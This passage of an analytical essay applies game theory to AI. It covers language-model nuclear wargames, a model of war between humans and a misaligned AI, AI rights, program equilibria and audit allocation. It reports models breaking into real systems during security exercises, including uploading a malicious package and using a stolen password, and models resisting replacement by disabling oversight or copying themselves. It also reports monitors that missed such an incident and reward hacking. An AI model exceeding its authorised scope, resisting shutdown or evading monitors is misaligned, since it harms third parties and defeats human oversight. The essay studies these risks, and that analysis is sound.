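A player who strictly prefers one option and always chooses it would give the same answer every time. These models do not, but they may still have stable tendencies. If a model gave its most common answer to each prompt 85% of the time, all five runs would match about 44% of the time, a pattern that looks like quantal response. Some variation was inevitable because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities. The order in which the answers were listed seems to have mattered little in the escalation scenarios, where models chose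 each position between 17% and 23% of the time.

It would be harder to defend the variation as a deliberate mixed strategy. As in Chicken, the options would have to be equally good, and nothing suggests that a nuclear threat and a conventional one are equally good in a quarter of these scenarios. It is more natural to treat "what the model would do" as a set of probabilities, which can't be estimated well from one run. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time on some prompt, a single run will miss this four times in five, and five runs will all miss it about a third of the time.

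Averages also hide differences in how consistently models answer. DeepSeek often recommended nuclear threats, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Gemini was the most consistent model but recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, so a procurement officer would have been wrong to assume that the most consistent model was the safest.

Some of the variation depended on which country the models advised. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because governments have different doctrines and good advice might differ too. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect. They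 raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models.

A model's behaviour in a crisis also poorly predicted its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. In the proliferation scenarios, at least 99% of each model's answers were against acquiring nuclear weapons.

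The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether an expert's own answers would be more consistent than a model's. It also makes models choose from a fixed list of answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions to them.

The use rate below 2% is a share of individual choices, while Payne's 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike. Payne's games lasted an average of 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one, which is about half of Payne's figure. The models, scenarios, rules and lists of actions also differed, and any of these could help explain the rest of the gap.

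### Why the models escalate

Language models may escalate in simulated crises because of the text they were trained on. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Herman Kahn and others, are about threats and resolve, while much less has been published on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would therefore get a one-sided picture. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible but untested.

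League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that the design of the game causes escalation. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals, and the crisis stopped short of war, with some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis again stopped short of war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

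They contrast this with Payne's finding of tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. They quote the figure correctly, though it may count some threats as use. But their experiment had only a few runs of each version, as they acknowledge, and it differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players could set their own goals and describe any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a list. Comparing their second and third versions is more useful because only Red's instructions changed, although with so few runs, luck could still explain some of the difference.

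Payoffs can explain the result. A government with no instructions can accept a quiet border. Once it has orders to resolve the dispute, a quiet border is a failure, and a challenger who loses by waiting is harder to deter. League and Dawson may therefore have changed Red's goals without changing its willingness to take risks.

Payne's games suggest that the rules don't fully explain how the models behaved. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond signalling. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in other scenarios, so a fixed disposition can't fully explain the results either. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. Because the assigned task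 stayed the same, this is consistent with training text influencing the models' choices, but safety training may also work differently in different languages.

The two explanations are compatible. A model may adopt an objective stated in the prompt, but when the prompt leaves the payoffs open, the model has to fill them in, most likely from its training. Other simulations have produced calmer results than Payne's. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes model-run crises in which nuclear use was usually limited and stalemate was the most common outcome.

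The models may also be repeating history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The small model that could solve textbook games but not new ones failed in a similar way. An analyst who used such a model to forecast an adversary's actions would get a version of past events with the names changed.

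Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames with language models should serve only as stress tests of the models for now, and that no such game should inform policy without an auditable case that relying on it is safe. League and Dawson are more hopeful about what these games could reveal, and suggest comparing the models' play with calculated equilibria as one way to calibrate them. Their first proposal needs fewer resources. It involves a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, varying whether the model receives a goal and whether it picks from a list. This would separate the effects of the two differences between their game and Payne's. It would not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because the model's training text would be the same in every run.

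## A misaligned AI as the opponent

An AI system could come into conflict with its developers if it pursued goals they did not want and they tried to stop it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model that conflict as a game. They conclude that, under present law, each side's best strategy is to destroy or permanently disable the other, and that giving AIs a few legal rights could change this.

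### Why each side attacks

Their model applies to AIs that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate what people will do, and are moderately powerful. A moderately powerful AI is one that people cannot reliably control but that cannot be sure of defeating them. People can switch off a weaker AI, and a much stronger one has little to fear from them.

Salib and Goldstein expect conflicting goals because developers cannot write a goal directly into a system. Instead, developers reward behaviour during training, and the system may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the reward. For example, an AI trained on a boat-racing video game learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly for points, and never finished the race.

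An AI is legally property, so its owner may retrain or delete it. A company has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. The AI has good reason to resist, since it can't achieve anything once deleted. If it does resist, the government will probably side with the company. In the model, each side can either attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. Shutting an AI down and retraining it both count as attacks. The table lists the humans' payoff first.

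| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans do better to attack whether the AI attacks them (a payoff of 1,000 rather than 0) or ignores them (5,000 rather than 3,000). The same is true for the AI, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The only equilibrium is war, although both sides would prefer peace.

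Only the order of the payoffs matters here. A lone attack is worth more than peace because Salib and Goldstein assume that the attacker has the advantage and takes whatever survives. If each side relied on the other so heavily that a lone attack was worth only 2,500, peace would also be an equilibrium, and a side would do better to keep it whenever it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would. They accept that other games might fit, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Choosing the hardest case is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it is weak support for their claim that war is the default.

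These analyses also treat humanity as one player. This is a bigger simplification for humans than for the AI, whose copies may all share the same goals. A company that shuts down a dangerous system gets most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone.

### How trade could make peace possible

Promising AIs that nobody will delete them can prevent a war only for some payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, humans keep the AI working mostly for them, and it obeys. Humans get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, which is better for it than a war. This fails if a lone attack is worth slightly less, say 3,999, because humans would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which adds up to more than the total available. The AI would also have reason to expect humans to break the promise later, because keeping it makes them worse off.

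Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and use that power for its own ends. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the winner would leave no court to enforce it, but courts can enforce small trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades give each side slightly more than the 5,000 it would get by attacking alone.

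| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein point out that war is still an equilibrium, but peaceful trade is now one too. They think the players would probably settle on trade because its payoffs are much higher. They also think that granting rights early would show the AI that humans intend to cooperate.

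The longer trade lasts, the more it is worth in total, and the less sure each side must be that the other will trade. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will. The threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17% if it is worth 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the practice of giving future payoffs less weight, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose that after each trade there is a 0.1% chance that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. The expected number of trades is then 1,000, worth 3,000 in total, so trade never beats a lone attack, however long both sides intend to continue. For trade to be better, the chance would have to be below 0.06%. Larger trades would raise this limit, but nobody knows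 how large they would be compared with the prize of victory.

The article's formal appendix has another weakness. In its three-round game, each trade is worth 4 and a lone attack is worth 10, so trading throughout, for a total of 12, is an equilibrium. This works because an attacker's total is 10 whenever it attacks, as if it lost its earnings from earlier trades. If it kept them, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18. Both sides would therefore attack in the last round and, by backward induction, in the first. The main argument avoids this problem only by assuming that nobody knows which trade will be the last.

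There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But people who trade may also come to like or trust each other, whereas in the model an AI's payoffs alone must give it enough reason to keep the peace.

### A much stronger AI

The most serious objection is that an AI far more capable than people would have no need to trade with them. Salib and Goldstein reply with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may hire an accountant to do her taxes even if she could do them faster herself, because she earns more by spending that time on legal work. An AI that wants to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to repair its servers so that it can save its scarce computer chips for mathematics.

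Whether an AI gains more from trading with humans than from taking their resources depends on what it is short of. Suppose a repair would use computing power worth 100 to the AI, and a human will do it for goods worth 20 to the AI, so hiring the human saves it 80. If the energy that keeps the human alive would be worth 150 to the AI, it does better to take the energy and do the repair itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might "let humans starve in the dark".

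They also argue that war would be costly even for a strong AI. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is worth 40% of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI becomes strong enough to win 95% of the time, war is worth 76% to the AI and 4% to humans. Both sides still prefer some peaceful divisions to war, but those divisions leave humans with between 4% and 24%.

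Humans who see this coming may prefer to fight while the odds are even. Waiting makes sense only if trade increases total resources by at least two thirds. If they expect to end up with just 4%, the total has to grow tenfold. This is Fearon's commitment problem with a rising power. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade avoid this problem, but that depends on how fast the gains grow compared with the AI's strength.

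Rights might make an AI stronger by letting it buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it, although they concede that the later war might be harder to win. They would also forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. Their reply depends on the conflict being a Prisoner's Dilemma. If peace was possible without rights, granting them might make an otherwise peaceful AI strong enough to start a war.

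### Does an AI have stable payoffs?

An AI can weigh thousands of future trades against one attack only if it pursues much the same goals throughout. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether AI failures look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like random error. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it variance.

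Hägele and colleagues generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This also held when they compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were often no more consistent than smaller models, and sometimes less. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

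This is good evidence against assuming that every harmful action is part of a plan, but weaker evidence about goals, because behavior can vary while the goal stays the same. A burglar may try a different window each night, and an attacker who plays a mixed strategy varies targets on purpose. The models also date from 2025, and current systems can carry out much longer tasks.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), however, reports a result that seems to support the rational actor model. It tested whether models' choices between pairs of outcomes fitted a single scale of payoffs, and found that the fit improved as models grew. The largest models gave cyclical answers, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, for less than 1% of triples, compared with 25% if each choice were made by tossing a coin.

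The two findings are compatible, because a model may rank outcomes consistently when asked to compare them and still act inconsistently in a task with hundreds of steps. Salib and Goldstein's forecast requires both kinds of consistency. An incoherent AI is less likely to plot against people, but it is also harder to make peace with. If an AI had a 0.1% chance of attacking by mistake in each round, humans could expect a payoff of only about 3,000 from trading with it and would do better to strike first.

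### What would count as a punishment

Threats work on a person partly because the person has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that expects to be deleted anyway has nothing to lose. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to the AI, and a failed one leads to deletion, worth 0. If its owner will delete it regardless, good behaviour is also worth 0, and the AI gains by attacking unless failure is certain. If good behaviour is worth 4, because the AI can earn and keep computing power, a chance of failure above 60% deters it. This example applies Zagare's point about the value of the status quo to an AI.

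Once an AI owns something, courts can fine it or bar it from certain trades. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much an offence helped the AI gain power, because the offence may cause no immediate damage.

Copying makes every punishment harder to apply. An AI that cares only about its goal loses little when someone deletes one copy and another carries on. If investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten copies, they have about a 35% chance of finding them all. Retraining may be as bad as deletion for such an AI, since the new version would pursue something else. But neither would deter an AI that gives no weight to what happens after its current task. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which models that faced replacement tried to disable oversight or copy themselves to another server. In at least some of these tests, the researchers had given the model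 the goal it was protecting. The results show that models can reason this way, but not which punishments would deter models that haven't been given such a goal.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest a "dead hand", a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI defeated humanity. Suppose this cut the AI's payoff for attacking while humans stay peaceful from 5,000 to 2,500. The AI would then prefer peace if it trusted humans to keep it. But humans would still gain by attacking, as in the original game, and the AI would know it, so war would remain the only equilibrium. Peace also requires removing humans' incentive to strike first, which trade is supposed to do.

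### Models that explained away the evidence

A threat or a warning also has to change what the AI believes and does. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. Its instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

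In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation, and it called the real websites it found part of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

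Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions. It behaved like an analyst who dismisses each warning separately and returns to the original estimate every time.

The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When they added signs that the target was real, just before the model settled on its plan, the share of replays in which its output described the target as real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in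 22% of replays.

If finishing the exercise is worth 1 when the target is simulated, and attacking a real company is worth −30, the model should stop when it puts the chance that the target is real above about 3%. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the chance at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding, it revised the figure to 1–2% or less. It seems to have adjusted its belief to fit its decision. The model may also have given little weight to real harm, in which case its payoffs were at fault as well. Its behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, a difficulty analysts also have with foreign leaders.

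The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the target was real, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model usually carried on.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures because the models' outputs repeatedly described the setting as a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on those descriptions. A configuration error also cannot explain every such case, because *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one in which British government testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised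 actions.

These incidents are poor evidence for the war Salib and Goldstein describe, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to escape oversight. The incidents much more strongly support the concern that a capable model can have the right information and still not act on it. Subtle warnings may fail to deter such a system because it may treat them as part of the exercise. The timing of a warning also matters. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when Anthropic had just reminded it which systems were off limits, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

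### Promises and threats in code

Software might be able to make more credible promises than people can, because others can read its code. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, analyses games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's before acting.

Suppose both sides in Salib and Goldstein's first game, which is played once and with no trade, submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, ignore. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both ignore and each side gets 3,000. A side that submits anything else faces an attack and gets at most 1,000. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so peace is an equilibrium even though attack was dominant in the original game.

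But two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, so this approach adds equilibria without determining which one the players reach. The matching program is also fragile, because one extra space in the other side's text would make it attack. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust version in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, it keeps the peace without checking the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs keep the peace even if their texts differ, while a program that always attacks earns an average of only 1,200 against one.

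People cannot submit themselves as programs, but they may be able to simulate an AI by running a copy of it before trusting it. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games of this kind in 2023. Suppose a human can choose whether to give an AI a job. If the human doesn't hire the AI, both get 0. If the AI is hired and does the job honestly, both get 1. If it cheats, it gets 2 and the human loses 2. Without simulation, the AI would cheat if hired, so the human never hires it.

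The equilibrium changes if the human can pay 0.1 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. If the AI were always honest, the human would stop paying to simulate it, and the AI would then gain by cheating. In the new equilibrium, the human simulates the AI half the time and the AI cheats 5% of the time. The human averages 0.85 and the AI averages 1, so both do much better than without simulation. Kovařík and his co-authors also found games in which the ability to simulate leaves both players worse off.

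These results require the copy to do exactly what the original will do. Current models often give different answers on different runs, so a single run can be misleading. For example, the run in which Anthropic's research model stopped was unusual. A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test. The source code does not help much either, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret as a strategy.

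Automation can make threats as well as promises more credible. A defender who would rather yield than fight when challenged can hand the decision in advance to a machine programmed to carry out the threat. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025), using survey experiments in which British members of parliament and the public considered a Russian invasion of Estonia with nuclear threats. Automated threats could seem more credible than threats that left the decision to people, and could make respondents more willing to back down. Surveying politicians makes the study more informative than one of students would be, but the respondents were not facing a real war.

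Making a threat automatic makes it more credible, but the system will then carry it out even if the challenge was a mistake. This is one reason Schelling preferred threatening a risk of disaster to threatening certain disaster. A dead hand used against an AI has the same problem. Mythos 5 continued despite signs that its target was real, and an AI like that might also continue despite a warning about the device.

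### Auditing against the worst case

Kim and colleagues avoid most of these questions by not treating the AI as a player with goals. In their short proposal, which has no experiments, the defender is an organisation with limited time for audits. The attacker may be a person who corrupts training data or exploits a model's weaknesses, or a stand-in for the worst that could go wrong. They suggest using security games to decide which data to recheck, which uses of a model to test before release, and which model to trust with which task.

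Suppose an auditor can review a model's medical advice or its programming work on any given day, but not both. An unreviewed failure does 9 units of harm in medicine and 3 in programming, and a review prevents that harm. By the method used for airport patrols, the auditor should review medicine three quarters of the time, which limits the average harm to 2.25 units whichever area the failure occurs in.

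| Plan | Failure always in medicine | Failure always in programming | Failure in programming 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine three quarters of the time | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Always programming | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Always medicine | 0 | 3 | 2.70 |

The first plan's guarantee holds whether the failures come from a scheming AI, an incoherent one or a malicious user, so the auditor doesn't need to know what the AI wants or believes. This helps considerably because both are so uncertain. But if nobody is aiming at the weak spot and nine failures in ten are in programming, the auditor loses 2.25 when a better-informed plan would lose only 0.90. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the game assumes a very strong adversary, and suggest studying what auditors could guarantee against weaker ones.

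The guarantee also holds only if the payoffs are accurate and the list of targets is complete. Kim and colleagues say that the payoffs are hard to estimate and that the set of possible tasks is open-ended. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its limits. An auditor cannot assign reviews to a target missing from the list, just as the border defender could not guard a track she thought impassable.

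A review may also miss failures in the target it covers. When Anthropic later ran one set of its new automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because they classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning. If a review of medicine catches only half the failures, the auditor's best plan against the worst case is to review medicine every day, and even then the average loss from a failure in medicine rises from 2.25 to 4.50. If the auditor wrongly believes the reviews are perfect and reviews medicine only three days in four, that average loss is 5.63.
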